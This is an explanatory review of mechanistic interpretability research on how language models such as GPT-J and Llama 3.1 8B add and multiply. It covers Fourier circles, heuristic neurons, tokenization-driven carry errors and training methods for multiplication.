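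*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described an alternative to the clock algorithm, called the pizza algorithm, in some small transformers. Adding the coordinates of two points on a circle gives a point in the direction midway between them, at half the sum of their angles. The network must then get from half the sum to the full sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work that found MLP layers doing this by a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons each contribute a small part of the total. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), training settings can determine which mechanism a small network learns.

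If one-layer networks trained on a single task can differ this much, a large model may well use several methods at once. The helix for the sum has less effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that Llama also adds in other ways, which they tentatively attribute to its more complicated MLP layers. The clock algorithm also can't be the whole procedure in a model such as Gemma 2 9B, whose tokenizer splits every number into single digits, because the model must first combine the digits.

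### How the circles get into the model

Zhou, Fu and colleagues found such waves in a language model before Kantamneni and Tegmark did. For *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), they took GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260. It correctly answered 99.74% of sums it hadn't seen. Its provisional answers in layers 20 to 30 were usually wrong but often within 10 of the right number, and the later layers corrected them.

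Zhou and colleagues then filtered waves out of the model's activity. Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers reduced accuracy to 35.9%. The last digit stayed right, but the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing fast waves from the MLP layers or slow waves from attention lowered accuracy by less than two points. In GPT-2-XL, then, the MLP layers mainly supply the size of the answer and attention mainly supplies the last digit. In GPT-J, the MLP layers build the whole sum, so two models can use similar circles but connect them differently.

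The errors of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 are mostly or entirely multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues take this as a hint that these closed models use the same features, but the evidence is weak because any method that treats the last digit separately could produce such errors.

More importantly, the researchers found that the circles seem to come from training on ordinary text. When they trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, without any ordinary text, it formed no circles. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small, with 124 million weights, reached only 53.95%. The researchers then gave GPT-2-small the number embeddings of a model trained on text, kept them fixed, and trained all the other weights from scratch. It reached 100% in all five repetitions. The embeddings had evidently gained something from ordinary text that training on the sums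 alone did not provide.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, asked what that something is. They found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including some that aren't transformers, and in some old word-embedding methods. The same waves appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 47 or 103.

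But a representation can contain a strong period-10 wave without containing a usable circle. Consider a simple example, similar to one that Fu and colleagues use in a proof. Write a number as *r* + 10*m*, where *r* is its last digit, and represent it by the single value *Ar* + *Bm*. The strength of the period-10 wave depends only on *A*. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.001, then 5 becomes 5.000 and 595 becomes 5.059, so all numbers below 1,000 that end in 5 lie close together. If *B* is 10 instead, the representation is the ordinary number line. The wave is as strong as before, but numbers with the same last digit are scattered along the line, and no simple classifier can pick them out.

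Fu and colleagues therefore trained models of about 300 million weights and tested whether a probe could read the last digit from the embeddings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave than the transformer and scored at chance. They then changed the transformer's training text in various ways:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
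|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per passage | 77.2 |
| Passages of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number per passage | 45.0 |
| Passages of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The waves remained after all of these changes, even the last. The usable circles depended on the words around a number and on other nearby numbers. So predicting ordinary text, in which prices, dates and measurements each follow their own patterns, is enough to teach a model about last digits.

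Training on addition can teach the same thing, but it does so reliably only when the numbers are long. If a model splits a nine-digit number into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum that wraps back to 0 at 1,000, so the model has to learn remainders. It doesn't have to when every number fits into a single token, and in that case whether the circles appeared depended on chance details of the training. This agrees with the results for Zhou and colleagues' models, whose numbers were all single tokens.

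The periods follow from base 10, since 10 is 2 × 5. Models that Fu and colleagues trained on base-15 sums learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. No such remainders appeared in base 16, which the researchers explain by noting that 16 isn't the product of two smaller numbers with no common divisor greater than 1.

Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Nanda's and Zhou's, for inferring too much from the presence of waves. This objection applies less to the helix in GPT-J, because the evidence for it includes patching as well as waves.

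### Ribbons, fibres and months

Three papers from 2026 examine the geometry of addition further. The one closest to GPT-J, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), compares how well several candidate shapes explain the activity at the equals sign in the same three models. Whenever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (the doughnut-shaped surface that combines two circles). Kumar and colleagues say this refines the helix account and doesn't contradict it. That seems fair, though their plain helix had a single circle, so they didn't test the four-circle version directly.

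Kumar and colleagues also asked which quantity each shape belongs to. They removed related quantities from the activity and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. In 81% of 1,330 cases it didn't, and they count those shapes as inherited from something else. The last digit of an answer never had a shape of its own. For 36+59, the circle that seems to stand for the final 5 may therefore belong to 6 plus 9. This corrects the shapes' labels more than the account of the mechanism, because inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others did. In GPT-J addition, removing an inherited shape at the equals sign lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points in Llama. Llama again seems to depend least on any one shape.

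In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, add three ten-digit numbers, and mapped its last-layer activity as it wrote each digit. The activity falls into ten clusters, one for each digit, and each cluster divides into strands for a carry of 0, 1 or 2. Between the clusters, the activity varies smoothly with what they call the carry potential. In 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the true carry is the whole part, 1. Wrong answers gather in the gaps between clusters and are mostly off by one.

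This neither supports nor undermines the helix, because we would expect the last layer to have clusters for the next digit however the model worked it out. But the carry shows that a model writing a long sum digit by digit has a problem that GPT-J avoids with two-digit numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that training can improve a model's internal representation of numbers while its accuracy collapses on sums with more digits.

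The strongest new evidence for the circles comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the model for which Kantamneni and Tegmark had the weakest results. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same circles as for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though language models represent the months on a circle of twelve, which Llama could turn by six steps to get the answer.

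Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching activity between the two tasks. When they moved the activity for "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". In the other direction, activity from the question about August made it complete an unrelated sum with 14. It sometimes gave 114 instead, an error one would expect from circles that can't separate numbers 100 apart. In 63% of the cases where Llama got the month wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplanted activity still produced the correct sum, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result to a month.

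They also trained probes to find the circles in ordinary sums, then used the resulting directions to steer the model's answers about months. For "four months after March", moving the internal sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and across their prompts such changes generally had the intended effect. A probe that had found only a coincidence in the sums would be unlikely to work on calendar questions, which were not in its training data. However, the steering had to be ten times the normal strength, so other parts of the model probably also contribute to the answer. The addition takes place largely in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons.

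## The neurons that add in Llama

In the helix account, addition is a single procedure in which the model places two numbers on circles, turns one by the other and reads off the sum. In a rival account, the model instead uses many separate rules of thumb, each of which narrows down the answer a little. A single procedure should work even for unfamiliar sums, provided the numbers are within its range, while rules of thumb work only where enough of them apply.

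Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue for the rules. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B but report similar results for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found the helix in GPT-J, so the two sides don't disagree simply because they studied different models.

### Rules of thumb in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama short problems such as "226-68=", with numbers up to 300 and any of the four basic operations, and used activation patching to find the parts that affect the answer. Few attention heads matter; six are enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. In every operation, the same three heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign, one head for each. From layer 16 onwards, a probe can read the answer at the equals sign,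 so the researchers looked for the calculation in the MLP layers from there on.

They patched the neurons in these layers one at a time and kept the 200 in each layer that affected the answer most, about 1.5% of the total. When they set the other neurons to their average activity, the right answer still scored at or near the top.

To find out what a neuron responds to, they plotted its activity for every pair of numbers, much as the Haiku researchers did with features. They also examined its output. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. Researchers can convert that list directly into logits, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which answers' scores the neuron raises. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. On "226-68=" it therefore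 raises the score of 158, but also those of 157 and 170.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into five kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | the result lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | one of the numbers has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same, which in a subtraction favours 0 |
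| Several results | the result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, so they can't favour the right answer by themselves. They often write information that later layers use. Others respond to both numbers and raise the scores of possible answers directly.

As with the two paths in Haiku, the effects on the logits add up, so no single rule needs to be precise. In a made-up example, one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 130 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points. The other numbers from 150 to 160 get two, as do 138, 148, 168 and 178, and all the rest get one or none. With many more neurons, the right answer can lead by more, and no single neuron is essential.

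### Switching off the rules

An automatic test matched 91% of the top neurons for each operation to at least one rule. If a rule covers 1,000 problems, for example, a neuron matched it when at least 60% of those problems were among the 1,000 on which the neuron was most active, or the 1,000 to whose answers it contributed most.

The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It generally fell less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues say the model still answered many problems correctly because some neurons miss problems that their rule should cover, and because several rules support every answer.

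In a second test, the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules applied to each problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero. The labels therefore predict which neurons each problem depends on, which is much stronger evidence for them than a recognisable pattern in a plot.

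The model's mistakes fit the account less well. One would most expect a collection of rules to fail where it has too few of them, but on average Llama had more applicable neurons for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right. A shortage of rules therefore doesn't explain these errors. The researchers found only a slight difference in the neurons' total push towards the right answer, which was lower when the model was wrong.

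Nikankin and colleagues also traced the rules through Pythia's training, from the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic to the final one. The final set formed gradually, and the rules that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the effect of all the rules at each stage. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a problem made the model less accurate at every stage, so they write on their project page that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely. Deng reaches a similar conclusion for multiplication in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, where models learn the simplest shortcuts first and add more complex ones later.

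This argument is stronger against a second mechanism in other neurons than against an algorithm in the same neurons. To test for such an algorithm, researchers have to find out how these neurons work together.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a later release of the model. Their calendar questions are useful because the sum differs from the answer. For six months after August, the sum is 8+6=14 and the answer is February. On "6+8=", the answer is the sum, so activity that represents the sum is hard to tell apart from activity that represents the token "14".

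To find where the sum forms, they searched for small sets of directions in the residual stream that each carry one quantity. They used at most 16 directions out of 4,096. If a set carries the starting month, copying the activity along those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October. They tested the directions on prompt pairs they had kept out of the search.

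Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number of steps separately changed the answer as expected more than 90% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, these separate swaps worked much less well, but swapping the combined result worked in 85% of cases for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. That MLP therefore combines the two inputs. Plain sums followed the same pattern, except that swapping one of the two numbers alone worked only about 60% of the time.

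The model doesn't appear to use the circle of twelve months in this step. At the last token, where the model combines the inputs, the researchers couldn't reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, and by then the model has already computed the sum.

The transplants between months questions and sums also show that layer 18 produces the sum itself, not the month. With activity from a months question transplanted into a sum, Llama wrote the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never wrote a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. For March, a question that adds up to 3 made Llama write 3, and one that adds up to 15 made it write 15. In the other direction, activity from a sum made Llama name the matching month about as often as it answers comparable months questions correctly. For all three tasks, the best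 success rate was at least 40%.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions carrying the result. They scored each neuron from 0 to 1 by how much of its output lies along those directions, and chose a cut-off of 0.4 by eye. For addition, 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the layer. The neurons that passed for months (16), weekdays (15) and hours (26) are all among these 28, except one for hours.

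Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. When the researchers instead switched off every other neuron in that MLP layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. The pattern is similar for the other tasks, here with questions that go forward by at most one full cycle:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 left in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
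| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |

All other layers kept working in these tests, so the 28 neurons can't add without the rest of the model. Without these neurons, the model's accuracy is 24%, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, which suggests that Llama has some other way to get part of the answer.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, one neuron in the period-10 group behaves the same way for seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00, because the sums (13, 13 and 33) all end in 3. Each group writes to the circle with its own period, and the groups write in independent directions, so they don't interfere with one another.

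Llama's MLP layers have a feature that GPT-J's lack. Each neuron reads the residual stream twice and multiplies the two readings:

activity = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

Here *h* is the residual stream, and *g* and *u* are the neuron's two lists of weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If one reading depends on the first input and the other on the second, the neuron computes the kind of product used in the trigonometric identities for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step in GPT-J.

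Feucht and colleagues found that, on questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends on the starting hour and another that depends on the number of hours to add. In one period-5 neuron, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and the second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as 6 or 11. These readings resemble the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they depend on remainders instead of last digits. On plain sums, however, both readings of all 28 neurons depend on both numbers. The researchers suggest that the two numbers may already be partly combined when they reach layer 18, which would also explain why swapping just one of them often failed.

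Llama has only six neurons in the group for period 5, too few for a lookup table with one neuron per entry. Such a table would need 25 entries, one for each pair of remainders, or 15 if the order doesn't matter. Each neuron writes an arrow with a fixed direction on the circle, and its activity sets the arrow's length and can reverse it. The sum of the six arrows points roughly to the correct remainder.

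For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows should point to these positions, since the sum is 22:

| Period | Position of 22 | Numbers up to 50 at the same position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 turns | every even number |
| 5 | 0.4 turn | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 0.2 turn | 2, 12, 22, 32, 42 |
| 20 | 0.1 turn | 2, 22, 42 |

The measured arrows in these four groups pointed in the right directions. The groups with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this question, and the other four can't distinguish 22:00 from 02:00, so something else has to supply that difference. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods. When only the 28 neurons were left in the layer, most of the additional errors on plain sums were on problems with two large numbers, as one would expect if neurons with long periods were missing.

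The period-2 group consists of two neurons. One is active when one number is even and the other odd, and the second only when both are even. They write in opposite directions, one towards odd answers and one towards even answers. When the researchers switched off only these two neurons, probability on questions about months moved from the correct month to its neighbours. If the sum is 7, June and August become more likely and July less likely. The slower circles place neighbouring numbers close together, and the parity neurons separate them.

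### One procedure or many rules

The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. If a neuron's contribution to the right answer rises and falls smoothly with a period of 5, it contributes most to every fifth answer. Nikankin and colleagues' test would therefore label it with a rule about remainders, while Feucht and colleagues would put it in the period-5 group. The test records only the problems where the neuron contributes most and ignores the wave between those peaks, even though the wave allows several neurons to add up to a direction.

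Later counts support this reading. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same labels to addition neurons in Llama 3 8B. The most common labels were digit patterns in the answer (808) and remainders of the answer (596), compared with 387 for ranges. Many of the digit patterns and all of the remainder rules repeat at regular intervals, like positions around a circle.

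Where the accounts conflict, the evidence from layer 18 favours a procedure for addition over the unordered combination of independent rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. The six period-5 neurons aren't independent in that sense, because each one's arrow usually points to the wrong place and only the total is right. The same groups of neurons are also used for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours, which would be surprising if Llama had learned separate tricks for each.

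But the circles don't explain every neuron in the collection. A neuron with a period of 100 that is active for results between 150 and 180 should also be active between 50 and 80, and the subtraction neuron in layer 24 doesn't fit that pattern. Such neurons may belong to a later stage that converts the finished sum into scores for particular tokens. In GPT-J, too, one set of layers builds the sum and later layers use it. Both accounts could then describe parts of the same calculation, but the two teams used different releases of Llama and chose their neurons by different criteria, so nobody can directly compare their lists.

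The evidence for rules also covers more operations. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important to each operation were specific to it. For this reason, they call Fourier features a partial view. Feucht and colleagues tested only addition, so they didn't include subtraction questions such as which month comes four months before July. A model could use a procedure for addition and a looser set of rules for division.

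In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) looked for an arithmetic procedure in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model that got 79% of their larger sums right. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream after every attention and MLP step. The two numbers in the problem appeared as the top token only after attention steps. The right answer began to emerge from about layer 26 for smaller sums and around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones. For larger sums, it became the top choice only in the last layer, 44. This fits the pattern in Llama and GPT-J, where attention brings in the numbers and MLP layers combine them.

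In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers ever ranked first. Baeumel and colleagues take this to suggest that the model works like a function in which one number determines how to transform the other. This inference is rather weak, because the logit lens shows what the model would write if it stopped at a given layer, so it can easily miss a number that the model holds on circles and hasn't yet converted to a token. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues could change either number separately at the last token, so both were present there. Baeumel and colleagues themselves assume that the second number is present in some less visible form, and regard a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

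### Right sum, wrong month

Llama's mistakes on calendar questions mostly come after the addition, so patching often recovered the correct sum even when Llama answered with the wrong month. For "twenty months after October", Llama computed 30 but failed to convert it to June.

Accuracy depends heavily on how many times the sum goes past the end of the cycle. For months, the first row below covers sums up to 12, the second those up to 24 and the third those up to 36:

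| Sum falls in | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

Llama's accuracy drops when the answer falls past December, as one would expect if the model adds first and then converts the sum to a month. If it instead rotated around a circle of twelve months, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January.

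Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the conversion happens. Llama doesn't seem to have a general method for finding remainders. When they asked it directly for the remainder of a sum after division by 7, 12 or 24, it did worse than on the equivalent questions about weekdays, months and hours. It may have learned separate links from 13 to January, 14 to February and so on, with weaker links for sums that rarely come up in text. If so, the rules-of-thumb account would describe the conversion better than it describes the addition.

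Weekdays have no standard numbering. The researchers first assumed that Monday is 1, but when they patched weekday activity into sums, Llama's answers were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. For steering, they got the best results by treating Saturday as 0. The two numberings agree on Saturday, which is 10 in the first and 0 in the second, because 10 and 0 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. But they disagree on Monday, which is 5 in the first and 2 in the second. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days, though switching off the 28 neurons shows that Llama also relies on them for weekday questions.

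### Symbols, words and code

The wording of a question can matter more than its arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B got 81% of the standard months questions right, but only 19% when Feucht and colleagues asked what month a pregnant woman would give birth. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered its score on the pregnancy questions to 13%, so they still contributed to the few correct answers.

Naganna and colleagues examined this kind of difference using arithmetic problems written as symbols, Python code and short word problems. On the same set of 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B got 97% right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. They wanted to know whether the model uses different neurons for each notation or uses the same neurons for all three, with less success in some.

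They ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each notation, using problems the model had solved. The three rankings agreed most closely on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one notation. Switching off the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in all three notations, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer was nearly enough to preserve the scores of the right answers, as long as the attention heads and the earlier layers stayed intact.

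Next they took problems the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons fixed almost none. Two smaller Llama models showed the same general pattern.

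Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the state of the shared neurons and not from the use of different ones. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The copied activity comes from late layers of a run that reached the right answer, so it probably already contains that answer. It also works when copied into a run that uses the other notation, which shows that the final stages use a common format. But copying it would repair the failure whether the fault was in the shared neurons or in the information they received from earlier layers.

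It is also uncertain whether the shared neurons do exactly the same job in all three notations. For addition, 54% of them received identical sets of rule labels in all three, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The average over the four operations was 31%. Most of the other neurons had partly overlapping labels, but many neurons seem to respond to somewhat different patterns in code than in words.

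The tests covered only MLP neurons at the last token, not the attention heads that bring the numbers there. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small set of heads was enough to deliver the numbers for direct arithmetic but not for word problems or code. A model may therefore add the same way in every notation and still answer wrongly because it picks the wrong numbers out of the text.

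## Multiplying and adding long numbers

The sums in the earlier cases had short answers, which a model could work out in a single forward pass and often write as one token. A longer answer takes several tokens, and the model has to write the leftmost digits first. Someone adding on paper starts with the rightmost digits, because carries move from right to left.

### Carries that start at the far end

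4445 + 5554 is 9999, and 4446 + 5554 is 10000. Adding one to the first number changes every digit of the answer. A tokenizer that cuts numbers into groups of three from the left turns the first sum into 444|5 + 555|4 and the second into 444|6 + 555|4. The leading tokens, 444 and 555, are the same in both sums, but the first answer starts with 999 and the second with 100.

Whether a column receives a carry depends on the column to its right. If the digits there add up to 8 or less, no carry comes out, and if they add up to 10 or more, one does. If they add up to exactly 9, a carry comes out only if one came in, so the model has to look further right until it finds a column that doesn't add up to 9. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so in a random sum, looking one column to the right determines the carry 90% of the time, and looking two columns to the right determines it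 99% of the time. A model that looks only that far will do well on most random sums but fail on 4446 + 5554, where the carry from the units passes through every other column.

The transformer's design allows a model to look further. The whole question is in the text, and attention heads can copy from any part of it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) notes that the design can generally do basic arithmetic exactly. But training doesn't reliably produce weights that do so. One way round this is to train a model to write the last digit first, so that each carry is worked out before the digit that depends on it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey that includes some tests, reports near-perfect addition by models trained this way from scratch. The method is much less useful for a large model that has already learned to write numbers in the usual order.

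### Where the tokenizer cuts a number

Long numbers also raise an alignment problem. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied it in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. They gave the models eight solved examples, then addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, and compared numbers written with and without commas. The tokenizer has no token that mixes digits with a comma, so commas force it to group the digits from the right.

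| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it, plus any carry, as in 302 + 529 = 831. Without commas, the first pair gives 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the next pair makes it 1183. Only 118 fits into the first token of the answer, so the 3 goes into the second token, followed by two digits from a different pair.

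Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Most of the difference came from sums like the one in the table, whose answer has more digits than either number. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of those right. In nearly all the rest, it got the first three digits of the answer right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse call this pattern surprising and don't identify the mechanism. The misalignment they suspect is a plausible cause, because the fourth digit is the one that moves into the next token.

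The researchers also tested whether the commas helped for some reason other than grouping the digits. Dollar signs and hash marks in the same places worked about as well, so the familiar look of 8,302,080 wasn't the cause. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged didn't help. When the models first copied out the problem with commas and then answered it, they did nearly as well as if they had received it that way, so they could regroup the digits in writing even though they didn't do it inside a forward pass.

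The number of carries made no clear difference to GPT-3.5's accuracy. When the numbers were written with commas, it still got 25 of 1,300 sums wrong. In 24 of those, the error was off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token is added. The grouping of digits mattered less in a later version of GPT-4 and more again in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Sums of up to a hundred digits

Bie and colleagues tested a later generation of models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer. There were 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already got a noticeable share of the problems wrong at 20 digits.

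Two kinds of mistake account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one number had shifted left or right. For 555555 + 123456, the right answer is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5555550 and 123456 and starts its answer with 567900. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted by three places, and the Gemini models by one. This matches their tokens, since Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o appear to group digits in threes and the Gemini models appear to read them one at a time.

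GPT-5, which also groups digits in threes from the left, did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. At other lengths, each number ends in a shorter token of one or two digits. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so larger tokens may help if they are all the same size.

The other kind of slip is a close carry error. The model carries a 1 out of a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry out of one that adds up to 10. About one column in five is a close case of this sort. Bie and colleagues found that the errors look largely independent, as if the model ran the same small risk at each close carry. If that risk is *p* and a sum contains *n* close carries, the chance of getting through all of them is:

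(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Numbers of 75 digits have about 15 close carries. If, for illustration, the model had a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, it would get them all right 74% of the time. This formula doesn't fit the results exactly, because several models were more reliable at the last close carry than it predicts.

### What feeds a middle digit of a product

In a sum of two numbers, each digit of the answer depends on two digits and a carry of at most 1. Multiplication is much more tangled. Number the digits of two four-digit numbers from the right, so that *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the ones digits and *a*₃ and *b*₃ the thousands digits. The column for answer digit *k* collects every product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ for which *i* + *j* = *k*:

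*t*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from column *k* − 1

The digit written is the last digit of *t*ₖ, and the rest of *t*ₖ carries on to the next column. For 8331 × 5015 this gives:

| Answer digit | Products in its column | Total with carry | Written | Carried on | Products it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 1×1, 3×5 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
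| Hundreds | 1×0, 3×1, 3×5 | 19 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Thousands | 1×5, 3×0, 3×1, 8×5 | 49 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5, 3×0, 8×1 | 27 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×5, 8×0 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 41 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 41,779,965. The thousands digit depends on four products in its own column and six more that can reach it through carries, and there is no shortcut for it or the other middle digits. The last digit needs only 1 × 5. The first digits depend on even more products, but a model can estimate them. Since 8000 × 5000 is 40 million, the answer probably starts with a 4.

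*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models exploit this difference. The first one or two digits of a product correlate strongly with the first digits of the two numbers, and the product's last digits depend only on the last digits of those numbers. The models learned these patterns and often got the first and last digits right in answers that were wrong overall. At the time, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew.

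The carries are larger too. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gives the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column carries 17. It tested five small open models on multiplication without any working, using problems from one digit by one digit to three by four. The best model got 60.8% right overall. Qwen3.5-2B, with two billion weights, got 56.4%, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of its wrong digits were off by one, as you would expect if the carry was slightly too large or too small.

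In the tens column, 92.7% of its wrong digits had the same parity as the right digit (both even or both odd), against about 44% expected by chance. The model seems to have tracked parity more reliably than the digit itself, which would fit the separate period-2 representation in GPT-J and Llama. But Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the model's internals, and the Llama and Gemma models they tested didn't show this pattern.

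### Training that failed and training that worked

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what a network needs for four-digit multiplication. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 problems, using two layers of four attention heads each. They wrote the digits of the numbers and answers in reverse order, so that each carry was available when it was needed. This removes the difficulty that 4446 + 5554 illustrates, but multiplication was still hard.

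They compared three kinds of training:

| Training | Problems right |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | about 1% or less |
| Written working, gradually removed | 100% |
| Question and answer, plus practice at predicting the column totals | 99% |

Trained only on questions and answers, the network got about 81% of the individual digits right but almost never all eight. It soon learned the ones, tens and first digits, and later the hundreds digit, but never the other four. A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better.

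The second method, implicit chain of thought, starts with training examples that contain the full working between the question and the answer. After every round of training, the researchers remove another eight tokens of working, starting from the left. The network learns to do the removed steps internally, and by the end it has to go straight from the question to the answer.

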